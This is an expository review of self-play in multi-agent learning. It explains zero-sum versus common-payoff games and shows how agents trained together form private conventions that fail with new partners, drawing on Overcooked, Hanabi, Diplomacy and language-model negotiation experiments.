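Suppose you have to announce your strategy in rock-paper-scissors before your opponent chooses a move. If you announce a single move, you will lose. If you announce that you will play each move with probability one third, knowing this doesn't help your opponent, and your average score will be 0 whatever they do.

The minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928, extends this to every finite two-player zero-sum game. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, writes it as

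$$\max_x \min_y x^\top A y = \min_y \max_x x^\top A y$$

where $A$ is the table of the row player's payoffs, and $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities with which the players choose their rows and columns. On the left, the row player has to commit first, and on the right, the column player does. Both orders give the same average payoff, $V$, known as the value of the game. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.

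Roughgarden also proves that two policies form an equilibrium exactly when each guarantees its player the value. So if self-play reaches an equilibrium, the agent will average at least the value against any opponent, including people and programs it has never played. This guarantee is modest, since playing each move in rock-paper-scissors a third of the time averages only 0 against someone who always plays rock.

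The equilibria of these games are also interchangeable, a term from *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951). If there are several equilibria, each player can take a policy from a different one and the resulting pair is still an equilibrium. Suppose that $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria. Policy $x$ guarantees the row player at least $V$, and policy $y'$ holds the row player to at most $V$. When $x$ meets $y'$, the row player therefore gets exactly $V$, and neither player can do better by changing policy. So two agents from separate training runs can play each other without either getting less than it did in training.

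### What changes when the payoff is shared

In any equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, the other player is already playing a best response, so no change of policy can raise that player's payoff. What this means for the agent depends on the type of game. If $u$ is the agent's payoff, then for every policy $y$ that the other player might use instead,

$$u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{in a zero-sum game}$$

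$$u(x^*, y) \le u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{in a common-payoff game}$$

An opponent's mistake can only help the agent or make no difference, while a partner's mistake can only hurt it or make no difference.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games in which an AI moves first and a human replies. In the competitive game, the AI goes right and expects 3, the lowest payoff the human can force there. The human makes a mistake, and the AI gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the AI goes left and expects the human to pick the option that gives them both 8. The human picks the other option, and they both get 1, the worst result in the game.

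New partners can also fail without anyone making a mistake. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, trained pairs of simple learners on the A-or-B game, in which both players get 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. The pairs soon learned to match, and each of the two conventions emerged in about half of the trials. Now suppose that someone swaps the partners between runs:

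| | New partner learned A | New partner learned B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learned A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent learned B** | 0 | 10 |

The four cases are equally likely, so separately trained partners average 5, half of what each earned in training. In a harsher example from Nash, both players get 1 if they match and −10 if they don't, so the average after a swap is −4.5. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* points out that, in general, the result can be arbitrarily bad when players choose different good equilibria.

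MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, measure this risk by what they call vulnerability. It is the agent's payoff with the players it expects, minus its payoff with the worst players it could meet:

| Game | Expected payoff | Worst payoff | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Carroll and colleagues' competitive game** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
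| **Carroll and colleagues' common-payoff game** | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| **A-or-B game** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Nash's example** | 1 | −10 | 11 |

In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium policy is also the safe one. Common-payoff games have safe policies too, but self-play gives agents no reason to learn them. In the A-or-B game, tossing a coin guarantees an average of 5, whatever the partner does. An agent that has learned always to play A is guaranteed nothing, but it earns 10 with its copy, so it keeps playing A.

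*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) notes that self-play is not guaranteed to produce an agent that plays well with humans in games that involve cooperation, "even with *infinite* compute and memory". Its example is an agent that learns a cooperative game from scratch and can send free-form messages. The agent would almost certainly not end up using English, since any other code would work just as well with a copy of itself.

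### Can self-play work without a guarantee?

Self-play can still work where it has no general guarantee. For example, programs based on it have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation by proving that self-play has limited vulnerability if a game is close to a set of separate two-player zero-sum contests and an equilibrium of the whole game is also close to an equilibrium of each contest.

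A three-player game shows why the second condition matters. Two players can attack each other or the third, who can relax or defend. It is an equilibrium for the two attackers to fight each other while the third player relaxes. But if both then turn on the third player, that player loses to each of them, although defending would have carried no penalty. Experiments on a small form of poker suggest that self-play there ends up in a region where both conditions nearly hold. This helps explain self-play's success against several rivals, but it gives little reason to expect success in the A-or-B game, which is nothing like a set of zero-sum contests.

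More direct evidence comes from language models. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 chat about how to divide a collection of books, hats and balls. After each round of 500 games, they trained the model on the games in which it had scored above average. In the cooperative version, both players were rewarded with the sum of their scores. Training raised the model's average score from 0.7 to 12.1 when it played with a copy of itself, and from 4.6 to 11.6 when it played with humans.

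So self-play can improve cooperation with people. But the model knew English before training, so it already shared a convention with its human partners. It also had a lot to learn about the rules. It made errors such as invalid proposals in 56% of cooperative games before training and in less than 1% afterwards. After ten rounds, it reached valid agreements in 91% of games with a copy of itself but only 64% with people. Some of that gap was due to human error.

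The opposite happened in the strictly competitive version, where the model learned to reach agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4. This is consistent with the minimax theorem, which applies to agents that have reached an equilibrium, because ten rounds of training may not be enough to reach one.

Carroll and colleagues suggest another way self-play might succeed. They trained a separate agent for each kitchen, but they think a single agent that had to handle arbitrary kitchens might be forced to learn more general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use.

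The argument about guarantees therefore proves that even a perfect score with a copy does not ensure a good score with any other partner. The size of the drop depends on how many incompatible conventions the game allows, how much a mismatch lowers the score and whether the partners already share a convention, so researchers have to measure it with real partners.

### Zero-sum games never reward a joint gain

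An agent that trains only on two-player zero-sum games never encounters an outcome that is better for both players than another. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) proves a version of this for learning agents, showing that if two copies train on the sum of their rewards, the learning update in a zero-sum game is exactly zero. In rock-paper-scissors, the sum is 0 for all nine pairs of moves, so no change in play can raise it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the sum is −2 if both cooperate, −5 if only one does and −6 if neither does, so the same training would favour cooperation.

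An agent with perfect zero-sum play can therefore miss an obvious joint gain. Suppose rock-paper-scissors gave each player an extra 5 whenever the other player chose rock. Players can't influence their own bonus, so their best responses stay the same. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) uses changes of this kind to identify games that have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. An agent that has mastered ordinary rock-paper-scissors already plays the equilibrium of the new game, where it averages about 1.67. If both players always chose rock, they would get 5 each, although either could then get 6 by switching to paper.

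Competitive self-play does not reward honest communication. Suppose one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which hand. If the guesser wins what the hider loses, any hint that helps the guesser hurts the hider. The hider does better to keep quiet or lie, so the guesser learns to ignore hints and is right half the time. If both players win when the guess is right, an honest hint raises their success from 50% to 100%.

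Between these extremes, the amount of honest information depends on how closely the players' interests agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents a theorem that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel proved in 1982. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and can send any message for free. The receiver then chooses a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, while the sender wants the receiver's choice to be higher than the truth by an amount $b$. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the number, and the maximum number of intervals, $N$, is the largest integer for which

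$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

| Difference in interests, $b$ | Most intervals the sender can reveal |
|---|---|
| **0.01** | 7 |
| **0.05** | 3 |
| **0.1** | 2 |
| **0.25** | 1 |

With a single interval, the message carries no information, an outcome game theorists call babbling. A wider channel or a larger vocabulary would not help, because the limit comes from the players' incentives.

Experiments with learning agents partly fit this picture. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), agents learned from scratch to divide a set of items. Self-interested agents learned to negotiate through explicit offers but did not use a channel for sending arbitrary symbols. Agents whose reward also included the other agent's reward did use it. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a likely cause. When interests diverge, senders may send only what benefits themselves,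 so receivers have less reason to pay attention.

Agents that already have a language can do much better. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models claimed shares of a limited supply, and a round failed if they claimed too much in total. Under the most competitive conditions, talking beforehand raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2%. The players wanted different allocations, but talking was still worthwhile because they shared an interest in avoiding failure, which players in a zero-sum game do not have.

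The best reply to this argument is that cooperating also takes skills such as prediction and planning, which a chess player practises too. Experiments are needed to find out how well those skills carry over to cooperative games.

The argument shows that two-player zero-sum training never selects an agent for creating joint gains or informing others honestly, but the agent might still be able to do these things or learn them quickly. The argument also applies only when there are two sides with one player each. Team-mates can gain by helping each other, and so can allies in the three-player games that Hughes and colleagues studied.

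### Why a partner leaves bad habits alone

In a zero-sum game, self-play trains agents to keep exploiting each other's weaknesses, but in a cooperative game it trains them to avoid those weaknesses, because exposing them would lower the shared reward (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*). When a chess player finds a hole in an opponent's defence, the player wins and the opponent has to repair the hole. But if two cooks are making soup together and one discovers that approaching from the left confuses the other, they both end up with less soup. The first cook therefore learns to approach from the right, and the second never learns to handle an approach from the left.

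A pair can also get stuck with a poor solution even if neither player is ever replaced. The standard illustration is Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, in which both players receive the number in the cell they choose:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, but beginners have good reason to avoid it. Against a partner who chooses at random, row 1 averages −6.3, row 2 averages −5.7 and row 3 averages 1.7. The column player's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, as *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also calculates. Both players therefore start with their third action. If they then take turns to play a best response, the game goes like this:

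1. They start at row 3 and column 3, which pays 5.
2. The row player's best response to column 3 is row 2, which pays 6.
3. The column player's best response to row 2 is column 2, which pays 7.
4. The row player's best response to column 2 is row 2, so nobody moves again.

Claus and Boutilier saw their learners follow this path. To get from 7 to 11, both players would have to switch at the same time, because a player who switches alone gets −30. If the partner is choosing between columns 1 and 2, the row player should try row 1 only if the partner has a more than 47% chance of picking column 1.

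Occasional random exploration is unlikely to help. Suppose each player chooses the second action 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Row 1 then averages −26.45, while row 2 averages 5.1. The players reach the payoff of 11 in only one round in 400 on average, and the other rounds in which row 1 is played almost always give a bad payoff.

The same numbers lead to very different play in a zero-sum game, where the row player receives the number in the cell and the column player loses that amount. At row 2 and column 2, the column player gains by switching to column 1, where the row player loses 30. The row player then switches to row 1 and receives 11. The column player returns to column 2, the row player returns to row 2, and the cycle repeats. This isn't necessarily progress, since self-play can get stuck in the same kind of cycle in rock-paper-scissors. But the opponent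 forces the row player to leave row 2, and along the way the players visit the cell that the cooperative pair never reached.

Better learning methods can escape this trap. Claus and Boutilier proposed optimistic exploration, in which an agent judges an action partly by the best result it could bring if its partner chose the matching action. Such an agent considers row 1 worth trying because it could yield 11, even if it has usually yielded −30.

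*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses a version of the climbing game with 25 rounds and a highest possible total reward of 275. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic method earned all 275, while three other methods earned between 150 and 175.

Optimism helps a pair find the best solution, but that solution may not work with other partners. Both papers also use a game in which two different pairs of actions score 10, a safe pair scores 2, and combining one action from each of the best pairs brings a penalty. With a penalty of 100, the optimistic method scored the maximum of 250 over 25 rounds, while the other methods scored 50. However, each pair still has to settle on one of the two best solutions, and if half the pairs chose each one, swapping partners between runs would give an average of −45 per round.

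The climbing game proves that learners can all play best responses and still be stuck well below the best result. It does not show how often this happens in larger games, or whether better exploration could prevent it. Even a pair that finds the best result has no reason to practise for a partner who behaves differently. New challenges have to come from outside the pair, such as from a rival team, a changing environment or a different partner.

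### Why a hostile partner does not restore the challenge

In a cooperative game, a partner rewarded for making the agent fail can usually lower the score much more easily by refusing to cooperate than by finding a real weakness. The same reward works well in zero-sum games, where an opponent already has it.

Lauffer and colleagues give a small example in which one of the partner's actions earns both players −1 whatever the agent does. A partner trying to lower the agent's reward always chooses this action. Every policy then scores −1, so the agent cannot tell a good policy from a bad one. The researchers call the partner's behaviour self-sabotage, meaning that it goes against the player's own interests in the original game.

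Sabotage can be harder to spot when a designer wants a varied set of partners. One approach trains several pairs to do well together but badly with members of other pairs, in the hope that they will find different conventions. Lauffer and colleagues show what can go wrong with this common-payoff game:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The sensible solution is for one pair to play A and C and the other to play B and E. Each pair then scores 1, and mixed pairs score 0. If the first pair replaces C with D, its score drops by only 0.1, but a mixed pair that plays B and D scores −1. The training objective can therefore favour D, although C is better whether the partner plays A or B. Switching to D makes the pair's convention look more distinctive only because it lowers the score with other partners.

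The same thing happened in a small Overcooked kitchen. Two methods of this type produced agents that scored 240 and 220 with their own partners but only 1.25 and 2 with others. When the agents met an unfamiliar partner, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve soup, and the low scores made it look as if they had learned incompatible ways to cook. With a method that prevented this sabotage, agents scored 240 with both kinds of partner, so this kitchen seems to have almost no truly incompatible ways to cook.

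A hostile partner is not much use as a test either. In another experiment, Lauffer and colleagues paired agents from seven training methods with such a partner in a game where two players had to collect coins of the same colour. Every agent scored 0, including some that had scored 0.98 in training, because the partner refused to collect any coins.

A useful training partner therefore has to be difficult but not impossible to work with. To achieve this, Lauffer and colleagues require the partner's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the agent could adopt.

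## What happens when agents trained together meet new partners?

In Overcooked, Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, agents trained by self-play often score much lower with new partners, and sometimes score almost nothing. Researchers usually attribute this to private conventions, but a low score alone isn't enough to establish that, because an agent may also fail when its partner leads it into situations it has never seen.

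### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues designed five small kitchens for their Overcooked experiments, each difficult in a different way:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | The cooks easily collide in a small space |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | Each cook is better placed for some jobs than for others |
| **Coordination Ring** | The cooks have to travel round a ring without blocking each other |
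| **Forced Coordination** | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| **Counter Circuit** | Passing onions over the counter is better than carrying them round it |

A game lasted 400 time steps, and each soup earned both cooks 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided the recordings into two sets. They trained one model on each set to predict what a person would do next. One model served as a training partner, and the other, the "proxy human", served as the test partner. When paired with themselves, most of these models scored about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

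When paired with the proxy human, agents from self-play and population training performed far worse than those trained with the other human model. They struggled to match even a model that only imitated people.

Any agent will score lower with a slow or clumsy partner than with a copy of itself, so some drop was unavoidable. To find out how much, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the same proxy human used in the test. That agent scored much higher with this partner than the self-play agents did, so the partner's mistakes can't explain the whole drop.

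The effect was weaker with real people. Sixty participants recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model did better than the other two types in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Across all games, its advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The advantage became significant (p = 0.01) when the researchers excluded games in which people seemed to be testing the agent, for example by getting in its way, instead of cooking.

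Carroll and colleagues suspect that people reduced the difference by adapting. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying a soup kept to one route to the serving counter even if someone was standing in the way, and people learned to move. Other habits were probably harder to work around. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and kept colliding with people who didn't.

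### Hints with two meanings

In Hanabi, players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in the right order. A player gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, so players benefit from giving them extra meanings that the rules don't specify, such as "play your newest card".

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run. Some agents had an additional task, which was to predict whether their own cards were playable. Some used other-play, a method that discourages arbitrary conventions. These are the average scores out of 25:

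| Training method | With own partner | With agents from other runs | With other runs, worst agent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| **With other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| **With card prediction** | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| **With both** | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The four methods' scores differ by less than 0.2 points in self-play but by almost 20 in cross-play. Hu and colleagues also found that one basic self-play agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but a partner from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

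Self-play has since done better than the score of 2.52. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary learning algorithm but gave agents a larger than usual bonus for keeping their choices random during training. In Hanabi, separately trained agents then played almost as well with one another as with their own partners, and beat all the earlier specialised methods in cross-play. Self-play therefore doesn't always produce private conventions, and in Hanabi they depended heavily on the size of this bonus. The same approach failed in Yokai, another cooperative game, where a bonus large enough to make separately trained agents play the same way also made them play very badly.

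Language models may be less prone to such failures. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points in Hanabi, and teams made up only of o4-mini averaged 11.3. In preliminary results, teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored between those averages. Both models learned from human text, so they may share human conventions. They may also not depend much on elaborate conventions at these modest scores.

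### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a natural comparison because people play it both as a duel and as a game of shifting alliances. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control a majority of its 34 supply centres. All orders take effect at once, and a unit can support another unit's move, even if that unit belongs to a different player. In the "no-press" form, players can't send messages, so they can cooperate only through their moves.

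Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play without any human games. In the two-player version, France against Austria, it played 26 games against top human players and had an average score of 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. The researchers then trained DORA on the seven-player game and placed single agents among six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier agent based on human games, and the "human-started agent" used DORA's basic learning method but began from networks trained on human games. An agent as good as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3%:

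| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| **DORA** | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| **SearchBot** | DORA | 1.1% |
| **DORA** | DORA from another run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| **Human-started agent** | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| **Human-started agent** | DORA | 3.2% |

Two runs of DORA should be about equally skilled, yet each did badly among copies of the other, so a lack of skill can't easily explain these results. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that the runs had reached different equilibria. Suppose two allies can attack a neighbour from the north or from the south. Either plan works if one player attacks and the other supports that move, but a player who supports the northern attack doesn't help an ally attacking from the south.

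The human-started agent did very well among SearchBots and very badly among DORAs, which suggests that the starting point of training affects which conventions agents learn. But it also kept choosing from moves suggested by its original human-trained network, so the starting point was not the only difference.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* reports a later tournament in which DORA played 50 games, each with six humans. Its average score was 13%, with a standard error of 3 points, and it ranked 32nd of 43 participants. This is close to an average result, though far from its dominance in the two-player game. An outsider may find it easier to fit in with six different people than with six copies of one program, because the people probably share fewer exact habits.

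Two agents that trained by self-play while staying close to human play averaged 27% and 26% in the same tournament, and ranked first and third. Agents trained without that constraint, including one that had started from human data, got worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

Players' scores in seven-player Diplomacy always add up to 100%, so it is not a common-payoff game. Incompatible conventions can therefore cause problems even among rivals who need one another's help.

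### What does cross-play measure?

Each training run of a two-player game produces a policy for each seat. Call run 1's policies $a_1$ and $b_1$, and run 2's policies $a_2$ and $b_2$. If $J$ is the average score of a pair, the cross-play score of the two runs is

$$\text{XP}(1,2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(J(a_1, b_2) + J(a_2, b_1)\big)$$

The formula averages over both seatings because the seats may involve different jobs. Researchers usually train several runs and put the scores in a square table. The diagonal contains the self-play scores, and the other cells contain the cross-play scores. The difference between the two averages measures how much the agents depend on the partners they trained with.

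The cross-play average can hide large differences between pairs. Suppose two runs learn to go clockwise round a kitchen and a third learns to go anticlockwise. If pairs score 200 when they agree and 0 when they don't, the self-play average is 200 and the cross-play average is about 67, a score that no pair gets. A researcher who trained only the first two runs would miss the problem, because the cross-play average would also be 200.

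A single unusual run can also distort the average, because it is paired with every other run. In Hanabi, removing the worst of the 12 agents that used card prediction raised the cross-play average from 17.65 to 21.09, so that agent must have averaged only about half a point with the other eleven.

The runs may also not differ enough to represent new partners. Most researchers run the same code with different random seeds, while a real new partner may come from another team that wrote its own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* They trained other-play agents on Yokai with 22 variants of the code, which differed in details such as the network design, the learning-rate schedule and the discount factor, and ran each variant with eight seeds. They discarded the 11 variants that did poorly even in self-play. Agents from the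 rest averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, which is not a meaningful difference.

This is reassuring, but Wolski and colleagues tested only one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method. One team also created all the variants, and variants from independent teams might differ more. In Hanabi, the network design did seem to matter. Hu and colleagues' other-play agents with the simplest design cooperated almost perfectly with one another, while those with more complicated designs were less compatible. Testing only agents with the simplest design, paired across seeds, would have made the method look much better than it was.

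Cross-play between programs is an even less reliable guide to how well they will play with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play Hanabi with two agents, without telling them how either one worked:

| Agent | Cross-play score with other agents | Average score with people | Games lost through too many mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 20.99 | 9.15 | 85% |
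| **Other-play with card prediction** | 22.07 | 15.75 | 45% |

The cross-play scores are not strictly comparable, because the self-play agent's partners differed from it only in their seeds, while the other score is averaged over different network designs as well as seeds. Even so, a self-play agent that scored almost 21 points with unfamiliar programs scored less than half that with people. Programs that learn in the same way can develop the same habits, which may still make no sense to a human.

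*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in three-player Hanabi. Other-play agents scored 23.98 with themselves, 17.36 with agents from other training runs (cross-play) and 12.18 in teams with a program that imitated human players. A low cross-play score is therefore a good reason to expect poor coordination with people, but a high score does not rule it out.

### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

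The Button Game in *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows how agents can fail with new partners even when they don't need a convention. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights one of twice as many numbered bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal.

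Bob can always be right if he learns the rule about odd and even numbers. But a Bob who trains with an Alice who always uses the same button learns only what that button's two bulbs mean. If a new Alice prefers another button, he sees bulbs that never lit up in training and may guess wrong. In the experiment, ten pairs trained by self-play did well with their own partners and failed with others. A Bob who had trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with all ten Alices.

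To find out how much of the Overcooked problem was of this kind, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play in each of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens. They also trained ten with extra starting positions. For these, they let the agents play with one another, saved every tenth position, and started later self-play games from the saved positions. The agents met the situations that other partners create, but never learned from a game with another partner. These are the average scores:

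| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: other runs | Extra positions: own partner | Extra positions: other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

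In the first two kitchens, changing partners made almost no difference even after ordinary self-play. In Forced Coordination, the extra positions nearly eliminated the drop in performance with new partners, so unfamiliar situations must have caused most of it. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the same is largely true of Overcooked in general, and that the original kitchens are a poor test of coordination.

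That conclusion seems too strong for Coordination Ring, where agents still score 71 points less with new partners, compared with 118 before. Carroll and colleagues saw agents in this kitchen stick to going round in one direction, and Gessler and colleagues think it has two equally good strategies. The results also cover only programs playing with programs. In Cramped Room, separately trained agents played well together, but Carroll and colleagues found that people there still scored more with the agent trained on human play than with self-play agents.

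Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens where conventions should matter more. In some, only one cook can see which recipe to make, and the other has to cook it. Self-play agents learned private signals, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one simple kitchen like this, they scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with others. Extra starting positions raised the cross-play score only to −17, and they didn't help at all in a larger kitchen. An agent that knows every position can still fail if its partner uses the same signal for a different recipe.

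The extra positions helped much more in a kitchen where one cook could show the recipe by starting to cook it, raising the cross-play score from 36 to 112. A new partner can infer something about the recipe from an onion in the pot, but would need to know the pair's convention to interpret an onion on the counter. Scores varied widely between pairs in all these kitchens, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

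The conflicting hints in Hanabi are more direct evidence of conventions. Hu and colleagues worked out each agent's responses from games it had played with itself, so unfamiliar situations can't explain why two agents read the same hint differently. The Diplomacy scores don't distinguish between conventions and unfamiliar situations. Another run of DORA may have used incompatible plans, but may also have led its opponent to positions the opponent had never learned to judge.

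In 2019, Carroll and colleagues considered the rival explanation and thought it unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population had the same problem even though they should have encountered more situations. This is weak evidence, because the population had only three agents.

Their other argument relied on a planning program, which they could test in only two kitchens. At every step, it computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks from the current position, so it did not depend on having seen that position before. It still did much worse with the proxy human than with a copy of itself. Much of the drop seemed to occur because its plans assumed a partner that moved as efficiently as possible, and the proxy human was much slower. Clashing conventions may therefore not have been the main reason either. An agent can also fail because it misjudges its partner's ability.

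Newer experiments suggest that conventions persist even when agents train in varied environments. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two agents score only if both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with the goals in many different places did well when the goals moved somewhere new, but they scored lower with a new partner.

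The researchers also trained agents by self-play on many different Overcooked kitchens and then put them in Coordination Ring. Some agents holding an onion in the bottom-left corner preferred to go up, starting a clockwise route, and others preferred to go right, starting an anticlockwise one.

The best results in Overcooked are now well ahead of those from 2019. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with varied partners in many kitchens, and 73 people then played with it in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, two kitchens it had not seen in training. The players scored higher with it than with any of five other agents, and rated it better at adapting to them. All six agents were trained with methods designed for new partners, and the human test did not include an agent trained by ordinary self-play.

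## Does training on competitive games carry over to cooperative ones?

Zero-sum games never reward an agent for making both players better off, but the agent might still learn to plan or predict in ways that help it cooperate later. To test this, researchers can train copies of one model on different games and then measure how well each one plays a cooperative game. The experiments closest to this use language models, because a language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and try to play it, whereas a chess network can only take chess positions as input.

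### One negotiation, three rewards

In their negotiation over books, hats and balls, Liao and colleagues kept the rules the same and changed only how the other player's score counted. Each player knows only its own values for the items. After chatting, each privately lists the items it will take. If the two lists don't add up to exactly what is there, both players score nothing. Otherwise a player's reward is

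$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

where $X$ is the value of the player's own items and $Y$ is the value of the other player's items to that other player. Suppose a deal is worth 7 to one player and 5 to the other:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Type of game | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperative | 12 | 12 |
| **0** | Semi-competitive | 7 | 5 |
| **−1** | Zero-sum | 2 | −2 |

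The researchers trained a separate model by self-play for each weight. In the cooperative game, GPT-3.5's average score with people rose from 4.6 to 11.6, out of a possible 19. In the semi-competitive game, it rose from 0.8 to 4.9, out of a possible 10. Self-play therefore helped the model deal with people even when the players' interests partly conflicted.

Most of the improvement came from completing more deals. In the semi-competitive game, the share of games with people that ended in agreement rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Among the games that ended in agreement, scores hardly changed during training. After training, only 49% of semi-competitive games with people, and 38% of cooperative ones, ended in a deal where neither player could have done better without the other doing worse.

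Training GPT-3.5 on a few hundred games played by GPT-4 was much simpler than self-play and worked nearly as well. It brought GPT-3.5's score with people in the cooperative game to 11.0, and self-play then raised this only to 11.7. GPT-3.5 also started out weak, scoring 0.7 with a copy of itself before training, while an untrained GPT-4 scored 8.8. Newer models probably have much less to learn about the rules, so the same training may not help them as much.

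The zero-sum version failed with other partners. Either player can block a deal by submitting a list that doesn't fit, which gives both players 0. A careful player therefore refuses any deal that would give it the lower score, so neither player can expect to win anything. Because so few games had a positive score, Liao and colleagues also trained the model on games that ended in a deal worth 0 to both players.

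The model then learned to list what its opponent should receive instead of what it would take. Suppose there are three books and two hats, and the players agree that the model will take the books. The model lists two hats. If the other player is a copy of the model, it lists three books, and the two lists are compatible. But a person also lists two hats, as the instructions require, so both players claim the hats and the deal fails. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without an agreement.

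This is a private convention like the ones agents develop in Hanabi. It can arise in a zero-sum negotiation because the players still have to coordinate their lists. Liao and colleagues attribute it to the small number of rewarded games, which let a few odd successes shape the training. They never tested the zero-sum model on the cooperative version, so we can't tell from this experiment whether competitive training carried over.

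### From noughts and crosses to Hanabi

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, each by self-play on one of three games. Two were zero-sum: noughts and crosses, and Kuhn poker, in which the deck has three cards and players can bet one extra chip. The third was Mini Hanabi, a version of Hanabi with eight cards in two colours and a top score of 4. They also tested the agents on Simple Hanabi, a larger version that none of the agents had practised.

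These are the average scores over 1,000 games, as percentages of the maximum:

| Training games | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| **Noughts and crosses** | 50.5 | 29.8 |
| **Kuhn poker** | 45.0 | 29.4 |
| **Mini Hanabi** | 55.6 | 33.9 |
| **Noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker** | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| **All three** | 54.3 | 36.8 |

Training on Mini Hanabi added 25.6 points to the Mini Hanabi score. Training on noughts and crosses added 20.5 points, or 80% as much, and poker added 59% as much. On Simple Hanabi, both competitive games added more than three quarters as much as Mini Hanabi did. If these figures are reliable, most of what the model needed to get better at Hanabi could come from games with no partner. Yuan and colleagues suggest that noughts and crosses taught general skills such as planning over several turns.

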